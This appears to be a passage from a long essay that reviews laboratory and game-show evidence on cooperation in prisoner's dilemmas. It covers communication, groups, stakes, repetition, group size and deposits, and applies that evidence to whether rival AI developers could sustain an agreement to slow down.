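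Camera and colleagues tried to fix this in a third version by making the statements enforceable. A player could pay 1 point to take 10 points from anyone whose move differed from their statement. Defecting gained only 5 points in a round, so even one fine outweighed the gain. Yet cooperation was lower than among players who couldn't communicate. The result comes from only 40 people in two sessions, and a player could still avoid a specific pledge by choosing "not sure". Still, it suggests that adding penalties to a public pledge doesn't automatically make it work.

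### An AI as the partner

People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine than by one to a person, and earlier experiments had found that they cooperate less with machines. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether talk would still help. In their experiment, 234 people in Britain each played seven games, with a new partner in each game and an 80% chance of another round after every round. The partner was OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 in three versions of the experiment and another person in the fourth. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, which gives g = 0.54 and l = 1.31.

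The second column shows how often both players cooperated. The other columns show the estimated share of human participants who used each strategy. Two less common strategies account for the rest.

| Partner and communication | Both cooperated | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no talk | 45.3% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| AI, talk before each game | 81.2% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
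| AI, talk before every round | 83.2% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Human, talk before every round | 69.0% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

A single chat produced nearly all of the increase in cooperation. In every version, the AI cooperated in the first round in about nine games out of ten or more, and it rarely defected first, so the pair seldom had to restore cooperation later. The people who always defected when they couldn't talk lost money by doing so. Against a partner playing tit-for-tat, which best describes the AI in that version, always defecting earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points in an average game of five rounds, while always cooperating earns 150. Cooperating was therefore already in people's interest, and they only had to learn that their partner would reciprocate.

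When people could talk before every round, they tended to play tit-for-tat with a human partner but seemed to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The difference in tit-for-tat is clear (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation is just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.062). Anwar and Georgalos warn that the two strategies look identical until somebody defects. When people could talk to the AI, fewer than one in six rounds followed a defection, so many of those who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may have been conditional cooperators whose partner never defected.

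The cooperation rates of 83.2% with AI partners and 69.0% with human partners also overstate how much the partner affected people's own cooperation, because they include the partner's moves and the AI was very cooperative. People's own cooperation was only 8 percentage points higher with the AI, and 3 points higher in the last three games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but only 40 with each other. The two versions with AI chat ran in Lancaster, while the other two ran in Birmingham. Differences between the two groups of students could easily explain a gap of 8 points or fewer between partners, though they are unlikely to explain the gain of more than 35 points from talking.

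Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people almost always keep promises to cooperate but carry out threats to punish only half the time. Their counts include messages from the AI, so they don't support a conclusion about people. In the version with talk before every round, the researchers could check 108 threats against what the speaker did after the partner defected. Human participants made threats in only 1.6% of their 849 chat turns, or about 14 times, so at least 94 of the 108 came from the AI. The AI also made nearly all of the conditional promises they tested this way.

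The conversations between humans were brief, with a median of two words per speaker in each chat, and contained no threats. Only 3% of speakers' entries stated a rule for the rest of the game, but 45% contained a promise or other commitment. Pairs evidently don't need to agree on a full strategy to cooperate most of the time. A short assurance before each round helps a lot if the partner has usually kept earlier ones.

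### What the successful cases had in common

Talk worked best when players could speak in their own words to the partner they were about to face. Agranov's review finds the same in laboratory markets. Sellers trying to keep prices high face a similar dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the others. Announcing future prices has small and usually temporary effects, but free conversation among all the sellers raises prices and profits. In a 2016 experiment by Harrington and others, announcements raised prices only when there were two sellers with identical costs, while free conversation also worked with more sellers and with unequal costs. Public statements by AI firms are closer to the announcements than to the conversations.

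To sustain cooperation, players must also be able to tell whether their partner has kept the agreement, or else keep talking. Dvorak and Fehrler gave some pairs signals about their partner's moves that were wrong one time in ten. After a single chat, cooperation in these pairs fell by 31 to 35 percentage points over eleven rounds. When pairs could chat before every round, it fell by 8 points or less. Dvorak and Fehrler compare this to real cartels, whose members can also break agreements in secret, and cite a history of a sugar-refining cartel whose members met weekly, partly to work out whether anyone had cheated. Rival AI developers who can't see inside each other's laboratories would probably need regular contact of this kind rather than a single summit.

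How well talk works is less clear when players stand to gain very different amounts. Agranov found that it did little in a trust dilemma in which only one player gained from moving to the cooperative outcome. In a public goods experiment by Chan and others, face-to-face talk raised contributions when people differed either in how much money they had or in how much they benefited from the pot, but not when they differed in both. In a 1994 experiment by Hackett and others, however, talk helped people with unequal resources make nearly the best possible use of a common pool in seven of eight sessions. A leading AI developer and one far behind may differ both in resources and in what they would gain from a slowdown, the combination for which talk had no effect in Chan's experiment.

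## Whether groups, leaders and high stakes change behaviour

The people in these experiments mostly decided alone, on their own behalf, and with little money at stake. Firms and governments decide in groups, through leaders who answer to others, and the AI race could be worth more to them than anything else they do.

### Groups in a single round

Groups usually cooperate less than individuals, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games where the players' interests partly conflict, and found that groups were generally more competitive.

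A recent experiment gives an idea of its size. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, had 398 students in Southampton make a single choice without talking to anyone. Some played as individuals. Others believed they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote. In the version with equal players, the payoffs were 80, 60, 40 and 20, equivalent to 7, 5, 3 and 1 on the common scale. In the other versions, one player had twice as much influence as the other, either over the partner's payoff or over their own.

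| Player | Individuals who defected | Group members who defected |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the partner | 43% | 69% |
| Less influence over the partner's payoff | 65% | 68% |
| More influence over the partner's payoff | 84% | 87% |
| Less influence over their own payoff | 54% | 74% |
| More influence over their own payoff | 74% | 75% |

Across all versions, 63% of individuals and 74% of group members defected. The gap looks largest between equals, but each figure comes from only about 40 people, and the difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance.

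Stronger players defected 80% of the time and weaker ones 65%. Wildschut and Insko attribute this to a stronger wish to win, which fits the reasons players gave for their choices, but the payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. A player earned a fixed number of credits for defecting and another fixed number if the partner cooperated. For the stronger player the two numbers were equal, 20 and 20 in one version and 40 and 40 in the other, so they earned the same from mutual cooperation as from mutual defection. They weren't really in a prisoner's dilemma and had nothing to gain from a deal in which both sides held back. A developer with a big enough lead might likewise see nothing to gain from a mutual slowdown.

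Researchers usually attribute the discontinuity effect to fear and greed. Group members expect worse behaviour from another group than individuals expect from another person, so they defect to protect themselves. Greed could be greater in groups because members can support each other's selfish choices and the group can hide who was responsible. People may also feel obliged to put their group's interests first, or tell themselves that they are defecting for their fellow members' sake.

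*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments that tried to separate fear from greed by matching individuals against groups of three. Compared with two individuals playing each other, this should make the individual more fearful but no greedier, and the group greedier but no more fearful. In both cases, the defection rate fell between the rates for two individuals and for two groups, so fear and greed probably both matter.

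The meta-analysis also found that the effect was smaller when the conflict of interest was mild, when group members chose separately, and when the experimenter had arranged for the opponent to reciprocate. It was larger when players could talk freely. The large gains from conversation came mostly from pairs of individuals. Groups may gain less from talking, because they trust the other side's promises less and are more willing to exploit a partner they do believe.

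Groups seem to care less about beating the other side when competing could ruin both. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes* (Wolf, Insko and colleagues, 2008) compared two versions of Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is worse than being the only one to cooperate. In the version where mutual defection paid very little, groups were no more competitive than individuals. So the discontinuity effect, the tendency of groups to compete more than individuals, may not apply to a race that all participants expect to end in disaster for everyone in it.

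The evidence is fairly firm that groups facing a single decisive choice cooperate less than the student data suggest. The size of the difference is less clear, because many of the groups were made up of strangers.

### Teams in repeated games

Groups also tend to calculate better than individuals. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude from economic experiments that groups are more likely to choose as standard game theory predicts. *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) reaches the same conclusion after reviewing 25 years of research on games including the prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game.

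In a single round, better calculation leads to defection, but over ten rounds it may lead to cooperation until near the end.

Kagel and McGee (2016), in *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, tested this with teams of two who discussed each decision. At first the teams cooperated significantly less than individuals, as the psychologists would expect, but they soon came to cooperate more.

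Team members explained their reasoning in the recorded discussions. They noticed that both sides would earn more by cooperating, expected their opponents to notice it too, and fully expected defection near the end. This strongly supports the self-interested view of cooperation, because the players told a teammate their plans at the time, so researchers did not have to infer their motives from their moves.

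The teams' cooperation unravelled, but slowly. Teams tended to defect in the same round as they had the time before, and when they changed rounds, they usually defected only one round earlier.

Teams also cooperate well when nobody knows which round is last. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) found that teams of two learned to cooperate faster than individuals and then cooperated more steadily. To test whether having a teammate was enough, they also had some people decide alone for themselves and a silent partner. These people behaved much like individuals, according to the working-paper version (Cooper and Kagel, 2022), so most of the benefit seems to come from talking the decision over.

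A two-person team of students is very different from a company board or a cabinet, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with larger organisations. Still, the results are reasonably consistent. Groups are most competitive in the psychologists' experiments that give them little reason to protect a relationship, and the gap between groups and individuals shrinks when the opponent reciprocates. In long repeated games, where groups do have a reason to protect the relationship, they probably cooperate at least as much as the student data suggest.

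This is only mildly encouraging for an AI race, because teams that can work out that cooperation is in their interest can also predict when it no longer will be.

### Executives and diplomats

Few experiments have included powerful people, and most of those used games other than the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) compared chief executives in Costa Rica with students in a trust game. One player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The second player always earns the most by returning nothing, and so is in much the same position as someone who moves second in a prisoner's dilemma and knows that the partner has cooperated.

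The executives sent considerably more money than the students and also returned more, so they collected more of the money available from the experimenter. This is some evidence against the idea that people who rise to the top of firms are unusually selfish.

In one version, the first player could threaten to penalise a partner who returned too little. The threats backfired with both executives and students. Fehr and List found that people returned the most when the first player could have made a threat but chose not to, and the least when the first player made one. Most first players still made threats, though executives did so significantly less often than students. Those who negotiate an agreement between AI firms might therefore get more goodwill if they have penalties available but don't begin by threatening to use them. But the experiment tested only small private sums, and a penalty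 large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating could work even without goodwill.

Policymakers have played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, recruited 102 policy and business elites with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy. They were more likely than students or members of the public to reject low offers. According to UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*, they also made fairer offers to each other, seemingly because they anticipated such rejections.

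A responder who rejects a low offer destroys money to avoid an unfair result, so this finding does not show that diplomats are more cooperative. A willingness to reject unfair offers can support cooperation, because it gives the other player a reason to be fair. But it can also prevent an agreement that would leave both sides better off. LeVeck and colleagues conclude that whether countries adopt global agreements will depend partly on whether they see the terms as equitable. AI developers near the bottom of the current ranking might well reject a slowdown that froze it, even if they expected the slowdown to make them safer.

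Leaders also differ from one another. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues combined behavioural experiments with a survey about trade agreements and found that more patient people were more likely to prefer treaties with many countries. Patience also matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the reward for cooperating in one round comes in later ones. However, stated preferences about a treaty are weaker evidence than choices with consequences.

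Taken on their own, the experiments with executives and elites make cooperation look slightly more likely than the student data do. This conclusion is weak because none of the experiments measured how often leaders cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the participants played for themselves.

### Answering to shareholders and citizens

A chief executive decides with other people's money, and those people can object. Cooper and Kagel's experiment with silent partners suggests that deciding with other people's money makes little difference by itself, but their ability to object seems to matter much more.

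Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, tested the effect of accountability on 236 female students in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each student talked by video for a minute with the person she was about to play. Some students played for themselves, and others belonged to a group of three that would share its earnings. The experimenters told participants in half the conditions that they would later discuss their choices with the two people on their own side of the room, and told the rest that their choices would stay private.

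| | Individuals who defected | Group members who defected |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Must discuss the choice with own side | 14% | 50% |

Being accountable to their own side roughly doubled defection among group members but made no real difference to individuals. When choices were private, the gap between group members and individuals was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The evidence that accountability widens the gap is modest (p = 0.041), and all participants were paid the same £1, though they didn't know that when they chose.

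Wildschut and colleagues describe an experiment in which group leaders who were accountable to their members defected more than unaccountable leaders or individuals did. They also cite bargaining research in which accountable representatives made fewer concessions, used more aggressive tactics and reached fewer agreements.

The likely reason is that people guess that their own side wants them to compete. Among group members who expected to discuss their choice, 55% thought their teammates wanted them to defect, compared with 14% of individuals in the same position. If shareholders or voters clearly asked for restraint, accountability might well push leaders towards cooperation. These experiments didn't test that, because the members never got the chance to say what they wanted.

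Behaviour also depends on who will see the choice. In *The role of identifiability in the reduction of interindividual-intergroup discontinuity (1995)*, group members defected less when they expected the other group to learn how each of them had voted. Leaders might therefore cooperate more when they know their rivals will see their choices than when only their own side will. Real announcements by firms and governments reach both audiences at once, and nobody has established which audience would have the stronger effect.

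Leaders' duties to shareholders and citizens probably make cooperation less likely than the student data suggest, at least while leaders believe those people want to win. The evidence for this is better than the evidence that leaders are unusually trusting, because it comes from several experiments, some of which used the prisoner's dilemma.

### Playing for large sums

Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the gain g and the loss l unchanged, so a selfish player faces the same game. Larger sums matter if people will give up only a roughly fixed amount of money to behave well. Someone who would pay $50 to avoid feeling guilty will cooperate when defecting gains $2 and defect when it gains $2,000. But if guilt grows in proportion to the harm done to the partner, the size of the stakes may make no difference.

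Few research budgets could test this properly, but television has done so. At the end of each episode of the British game show *Golden Balls*, two contestants secretly chose to split or steal a pot of money. These were the outcomes:

| | B splits | B steals |
|---|---|---|
| **A splits** | Half each | B takes everything |
| **A steals** | A takes everything | Neither gets anything |

Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal? Cooperative Behavior When the Stakes Are Large*, found that contestants chose to split 53% of the time, though the pot averaged more than $20,000. That is close to the 49% average from decades of mostly small-stakes experiments. If the pot is $20,000 and the other contestant has a 53% chance of splitting, stealing is worth $10,600 on average and splitting is worth half as much. About half of the contestants therefore gave up an expected $5,300 or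 so, which is very hard to explain as carelessness about a small sum.

But *Golden Balls* is a weaker dilemma than the one in most experiments. On the common scale its gain is 1, the same as for payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, but its loss is 0. A contestant who expects the other to steal loses nothing by splitting, because both choices pay nothing. Stealing also destroys no money unless both contestants do it. In an AI race, a developer that holds back alone might lose its market or its military security, so the 53% rate is probably too optimistic a guide to how often developers would cooperate.

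Contestants on the show could also talk face to face before they chose, with a television audience watching. In the Amsterdam experiment by He and colleagues, 77% of people cooperated after two minutes of unrestricted talk, in a game with a loss of 1. The show's 53% looks rather low by comparison. Larger sums may have reduced cooperation, but contestants had also spent the earlier part of each episode bluffing and voting each other off, which probably made them less trusting. Van den Assem and colleagues found that contestants were less likely to split with someone who had tried to vote them off.

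Contestants on the show cooperated most when the pot was small. The rate fell as the pot grew, then levelled off at a little under half. The researchers call this the "big peanuts" phenomenon: a few hundred pounds would normally seem worth fighting over, but it looked trivial to people who had just seen much larger sums in play. About half of contestants also cooperated on the American show *Friend or Foe?*, which used the same kind of dilemma for pots from $200 to more than $22,000, according to List's 2006 study.

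Later work supports the idea that people judge stakes by comparison. Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, ran three prisoner's dilemma experiments with 479 residents of suburban Tokyo and 162 students. Each person faced several different stakes. People cooperated more at the lower stakes than at the higher ones, whatever the amounts were. Most earlier studies gave each person only one stake and found that its size had little effect, perhaps because those people had nothing to compare it with. People who cooperated only at lower stakes also tended to defect in a separate game with a single stake.

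Very large sums can change other kinds of behaviour that seem stable at small ones. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) had villagers in northeast India play the game for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the sum grew, people became less likely to reject the same proportional offer, and at the highest stakes they rejected almost no offers. Diplomats who turn down an unfair share of a small sum might accept an equally unfair treaty if enough depended on it. That would make agreements easier to reach but weaken the threat of a costly refusal, which helps to keep people fair.

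Higher stakes therefore probably make cooperation somewhat less likely than the student data suggest, though the game shows are good evidence that some people still cooperate when thousands of dollars are involved. The finding about comparison is more worrying for an AI race than the average rates are. A developer faces many choices about holding back. Some, such as delaying a minor product, would set it back only a little, while others could lose it the lead. If firms behave like the people in Tokyo, they will cooperate when the stakes are low, and that record will be poor evidence of what they would do when the lead is at stake. Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators, who gave up about 11 cents a day, never faced a choice with such high stakes.

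## Repetition, hidden moves and the number of players

People who cooperate for small sums and defect for large ones may still cooperate when a lot is at stake if they would lose more later by defecting than they would gain now. Self-interest can support cooperation at any scale, provided the players expect to meet again and will notice a defection. An AI race may meet neither condition, and it has more than two players, which makes cooperation harder still.

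### Games with no known last round

Suppose again that every round has a chance δ of being followed by another, so that a game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. On the common scale, two grim-trigger players earn 1 in each round, or 1/(1 − δ) on average over the game. A player who defects on a grim-trigger partner earns 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which simplifies to

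δ ≥ g/(1 + g)

For payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, g is 1, so cooperation can be in both players' interest if there is at least an even chance of another round. Impatience lowers δ, just as a risk that the game will end does. A firm that sees an 80% chance of another round, and values a dollar in that round at 90 cents now, has a δ of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

People might cooperate more when δ is higher just because the game is longer. To test this, Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed, known length equal to the average length of the random ones. The 390 participants were students in Los Angeles. The table shows how many cooperated after playing three games of each kind.

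| Average length | Round | Random ending | Fixed ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 rounds | 1 | 31% | 13% |
| 2 rounds | 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 4 rounds | 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 4 rounds | 4 | 35% | 11% |

People cooperated more in games with a random ending than in games with a fixed one, especially in the round in which the fixed games ended. As players gained experience, cooperation fell in the fixed games but not in the games with a random ending.

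Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs that differed only slightly. The minimum δ for cooperation was 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second. When the actual δ was 0.5, both players cooperated 3% of the time with the first set and 19% with the second. So players cooperated more when δ was above the minimum, but even then most pairs didn't sustain cooperation.

An unknown ending doesn't always help. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) cites a 2015 experiment by Bigoni and others in which players could change their move at almost any moment. They cooperated more when they knew when the game would end. A player who defects in the last second gains very little, so a known ending does less harm to cooperation when players can react so quickly. AI developers need much longer to respond to each other, so their position is closer to that of Dal Bó's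 players.

### Cooperation that is possible but doesn't happen

When δ is high enough, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) tested whether people learn to cooperate or defect. They had 266 students in New York play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. Players earned 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation earned them 32, 40 or 48 points each.

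As before, the basin of always defect is the smallest chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner at which grim trigger is worth playing. The earlier formula still works with the average number of rounds in place of H.

| δ | Payoff for mutual cooperation | Minimum δ | Basin of always defect | Cooperated in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0.72 | Grim trigger never pays | 10% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
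| 0.50 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |

Cooperation was an equilibrium in every version except the first, but it became common in only two. Where it was an equilibrium but the basin was above one half, cooperation in round 1 fell from 31% to 22% as players gained experience. Where the basin was below one half, it rose from 47% to 71%, although three of the nine sessions ended with less cooperation than they began with.

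The minimum δ doesn't depend on the loss l, because it is calculated for a player who is sure that the partner will cooperate. Real players aren't sure, and they learn from the partners they meet. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, people were more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. A long race would therefore not be enough to make AI developers cooperate. Each would also need to think its rivals were fairly likely to hold back from the start.

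### Different beliefs about the end

AI developers don't know how many rounds their race will last, but each probably has its own estimate. Experimenters have created a similar situation by giving each of two players a private signal about the length of a game. One player's signal was the true number of rounds and the other's was five rounds too low. A player whose signal was 10 knew that the game would end after round 10 or round 15, but not which.

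Both players knew that the game would end, and each knew that the other knew it, but they had no commonly known last round from which to reason backwards. In theory, self-interested players could then cooperate until the next-to-last round, although constant defection was also an equilibrium. Many players kept cooperating after the round given by their signal.

Uncertainty can also make players nervous. Bruttel and others let players choose not to learn the length of a game. Pairs who didn't know the length avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle. The decline was especially fast if players didn't know that their partner had also chosen not to learn it.

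### When one side can win for good

In all these games, a defector still has to face the partner in the next round. A developer that got far enough ahead in an AI race might no longer need to fear retaliation, and would then have less reason to cooperate.

Suppose that a player who defects on a cooperator has a chance w of winning outright and then earns v in every later round. If the attempt fails, both players defect from then on and earn nothing more. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

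1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + δwv/(1 − δ)

As long as wv is no more than 1, this simplifies to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g − wv)

Take g = 1, and suppose that victory is worth 20 times as much per round as mutual restraint:

| Chance of winning by defecting once | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 |
| 2.5% | 0.67 |
| 4% | 0.83 |
| 5% | 1.00 |
| More than 5% | Cooperation is never stable |

In an ordinary repeated game, players who are patient enough can always sustain cooperation. Here, patience stops helping once the chance of winning is above 5%, because a patient player also cares more about the rewards of victory. These numbers are only illustrative, and v would be much lower for a developer that expected victory to be dangerous for itself. But the example shows why evidence from games that nobody can win permanently may overstate the prospects for cooperation in an AI race.

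### Accidents and hidden moves

Grim trigger works badly if players sometimes defect by accident. If a computer reverses each player's move one time in eight, at least one of the two moves is reversed in about one round in four (15 out of 64). Two grim-trigger players who both meant to cooperate would usually be defecting for good within a few rounds.

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how people deal with this. Their 384 participants in Cambridge, Massachusetts, played games with a seven-in-eight chance of another round. Players knew how often the computer reversed moves. They found out when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

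With payoffs of 8, 6, 0 and −2, where g is one third, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% when one move in sixteen went wrong and 59% when one in eight did. Rare errors therefore didn't visibly reduce cooperation, but frequent ones did. When one move in eight went wrong, people cooperated only 32% of the time with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and −2, for which always defecting was the only equilibrium.

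Players coped mainly by being slow to retaliate. When the payoffs could support cooperation, they kept cooperating 63–77% of the time right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Many said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones with these payoffs, and that the most successful players overlooked a first defection. The result seems fairly solid, because FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one successful repeat of the experiment in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

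Dishonest players can also exploit tolerance. Some participants reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping that their partner would take the defections for accidents. A developer that broke an agreement on pacing could similarly blame a misunderstanding or a rogue team.

In that experiment, players always saw which move had taken effect and had to guess only whether it was intended. Real rivals may not see each other's moves at all. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a number that depended on both players' moves and on chance. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the players cooperated more when the number reflected their moves more accurately.

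Secrecy can also delay discovery. If a partner notices a defection only after k rounds, the defector earns 1 + g in each of them before the punishment starts. Cooperation is then stable only if

δᵏ ≥ g/(1 + g)

For g = 1, the minimum δ rises quickly with the delay:

| Rounds until the partner notices | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If developers reconsidered their plans every month and a project could stay hidden for a year, an agreement would last only if each developer believed, every month, that there was at least a 94% chance the race would still be open the next month. Detecting violations sooner, for example through outside audits of AI firms, would make an agreement easier to sustain even without any new penalty.

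### More than two players

Market experiments give some of the best evidence on how the number of players matters. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (2001, published 2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had people run firms that each chose how much to produce. Higher total output lowered the price, so all the firms could earn more if they all held back, but each was tempted to produce a bit extra.

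| Number of firms | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 2 | Some collusion |
| 3 | About the output predicted for self-interested firms |
| 4 or 5 | The predicted output or more, and never collusion |

More time doesn't seem to solve the problem. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let such markets run for 1,200 periods. Two-firm markets slowly became more collusive, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other experiments in which fewer firms meant more collusion, mostly when the firms couldn't communicate. Free conversation may therefore matter more as the number of players grows, as it did for the sellers in the experiment by Harrington and others.

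Adding a firm to a market usually changes the payoffs as well as the number of players, so these results don't show which change makes cooperation harder. Martínez-Martínez and Normann isolated the effect of the number of players by comparing groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs designed to keep the minimum δ the same for every size. Cooperation still fell as groups grew.

They attribute this to uncertainty about what the others will do. If each other player independently has an 80% chance of cooperating, the chance that they all cooperate is 80% with one other player, 41% with four and 17% with eight. Group size had less effect when the payoffs already discouraged cooperation.

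In another version, players could choose any level of cooperation between none and full. This greatly reduced cooperation, even though it allowed players to build trust in small steps. Martínez-Martínez and Normann think that intermediate choices caused conflict to escalate. If developers behave the same way, an agreement to slow down "somewhat" would be harder to keep than one that clearly defines what counts as breaking it.

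How much damage a single outsider does depends on the payoffs. In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game, a cooperator's payoff depends on the share of the other players who cooperate. With g and l both equal to 1, one permanent defector has these effects:

| Group size | Each cooperator earns | The defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 2.00 |

In the group of three, the two cooperators earn no more than if everybody defected, so they have no reason to keep cooperating. Eight cooperators could tolerate one defector, but each of them would be tempted to become the second. If they can punish only by defecting, they hurt each other as well as the first defector.

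Martínez-Martínez and Normann contrast their game with a 2024 game by Boczoń and others, in which a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperate. A race for a permanent lead may be more like the 2024 game, because one developer that refuses to stop could win even if all its rivals stopped.

### Rewards, punishments and deposits

A penalty aimed only at the defector avoids hurting everyone. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 measurements of how rewards and punishments affect cooperation, most of them from public goods games. The average effect was d = 0.70 for punishment and d = 0.51 for reward, a difference that could be due to chance. On the conversion used earlier for communication, punishment would raise cooperation from 35% to 65% and reward from 39% to 61%.

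Punishment worked better when the same people stayed together over many rounds. Incentives also worked better when whoever gave them had to pay to do so, perhaps because paying shows that the giver cares about the group. Whether the incentives came from other players or a central authority made no clear difference. This is somewhat encouraging for agreements between states, which have no authority above them. But in many of these experiments a player could pay one unit to take three from someone else, and sanctions between large economies are rarely that cheap for the country imposing them.

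The averages include some failures. Balliet and colleagues include an experiment in which Herrmann and others ran the same ten-round game in many countries. Punishment had a very large effect in Australia (d = 2.14) but no detectable effect in Greece, Saudi Arabia or Oman. In two experiments by Tenbrunsel and Messick, people cooperated less when there was a penalty. A fine can turn an ethical choice into a business decision, though Balliet and colleagues suggest this matters less if the fine is strong and impossible to escape. They also warn that incentives can raise cooperation and still be wasteful, because somebody has to pay for monitoring and penalties.

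Punishment by other players is also weak when the last round is known, because a selfish player won't pay to punish anyone once the game is over. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), by Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, proposes avoiding this problem by collecting the penalty in advance. Players place money with a neutral intermediary during the game and get it back at the end unless they were the first to defect or to stop paying.

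The ten-round game with payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 1 shows how this works. Suppose each player deposits 3 points after round 8 and doesn't discount later rounds. The table compares what a player collects from each point onward, assuming both players defect after any violation.

| Decision | Keep to the agreement | Break it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay the deposit after round 8 | −3 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 10 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
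| Whether to cooperate in round 9 | 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Whether to cooperate in round 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 7 |

Backward induction now supports cooperation, because a player who defects in the last round gains 2 points but loses 3. Nobody has to force the players to put up the deposit, since refusing would end the cooperation and lose them 4 points. However long the game is, the deposit must be at least T − R, the gain from defecting in the last round.

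When players discount later rounds, the scheme analysed by Salizzoni and colleagues can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only where grim trigger could in an infinitely repeated game. The condition is essentially the same, δ ≥ g/(1 + g), but δ now measures patience. Two or three rounds were enough for most of the published games they checked.

Nobody has yet tested this scheme on people. It also needs an intermediary that all the players trust, that sees every move and is certain to follow the refund rule. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that countries could deposit government bonds, or that a computer program could hold the money. A program might remove the need to trust a person, but it couldn't detect a secret training run. The deposit must also exceed the gain from the last defection, so a developer that expected its final move to win the race would have to deposit nearly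 as much as it thought winning was worth.

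## Whether the race to build AI is a prisoner's dilemma

The calculations so far have assumed that a developer gains by racing while its rival holds back. Some researchers think this is wrong, because an unsafe race could end in a disaster that ruins the winner too. If so, the race may be a trust dilemma, in which each side does best by doing whatever the other does. Most of the experiments above would then be about a different game. Other researchers accept that racing is dangerous but think developers still gain by racing. Much of the disagreement is about how likely a disaster is, and how bad it would be compared with losing the race.

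### Adding a disaster to the payoffs

Suppose two developers each choose to pause or to race, with the usual payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1. If either one races, there is a chance q of a disaster that leaves both with −13 points. If both pause, there is no disaster. A developer can then expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 5 | 1 − 14q |
| **Race** | 7 − 20q | 3 − 16q |

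A developer whose rival pauses does better by racing only if 7 − 20q is more than 5, so q must be below 0.1. A developer whose rival races does better by racing too at any q below 1, because pausing alone would leave it facing the risk of disaster and also falling behind. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is below 10% and a trust dilemma if it is above.

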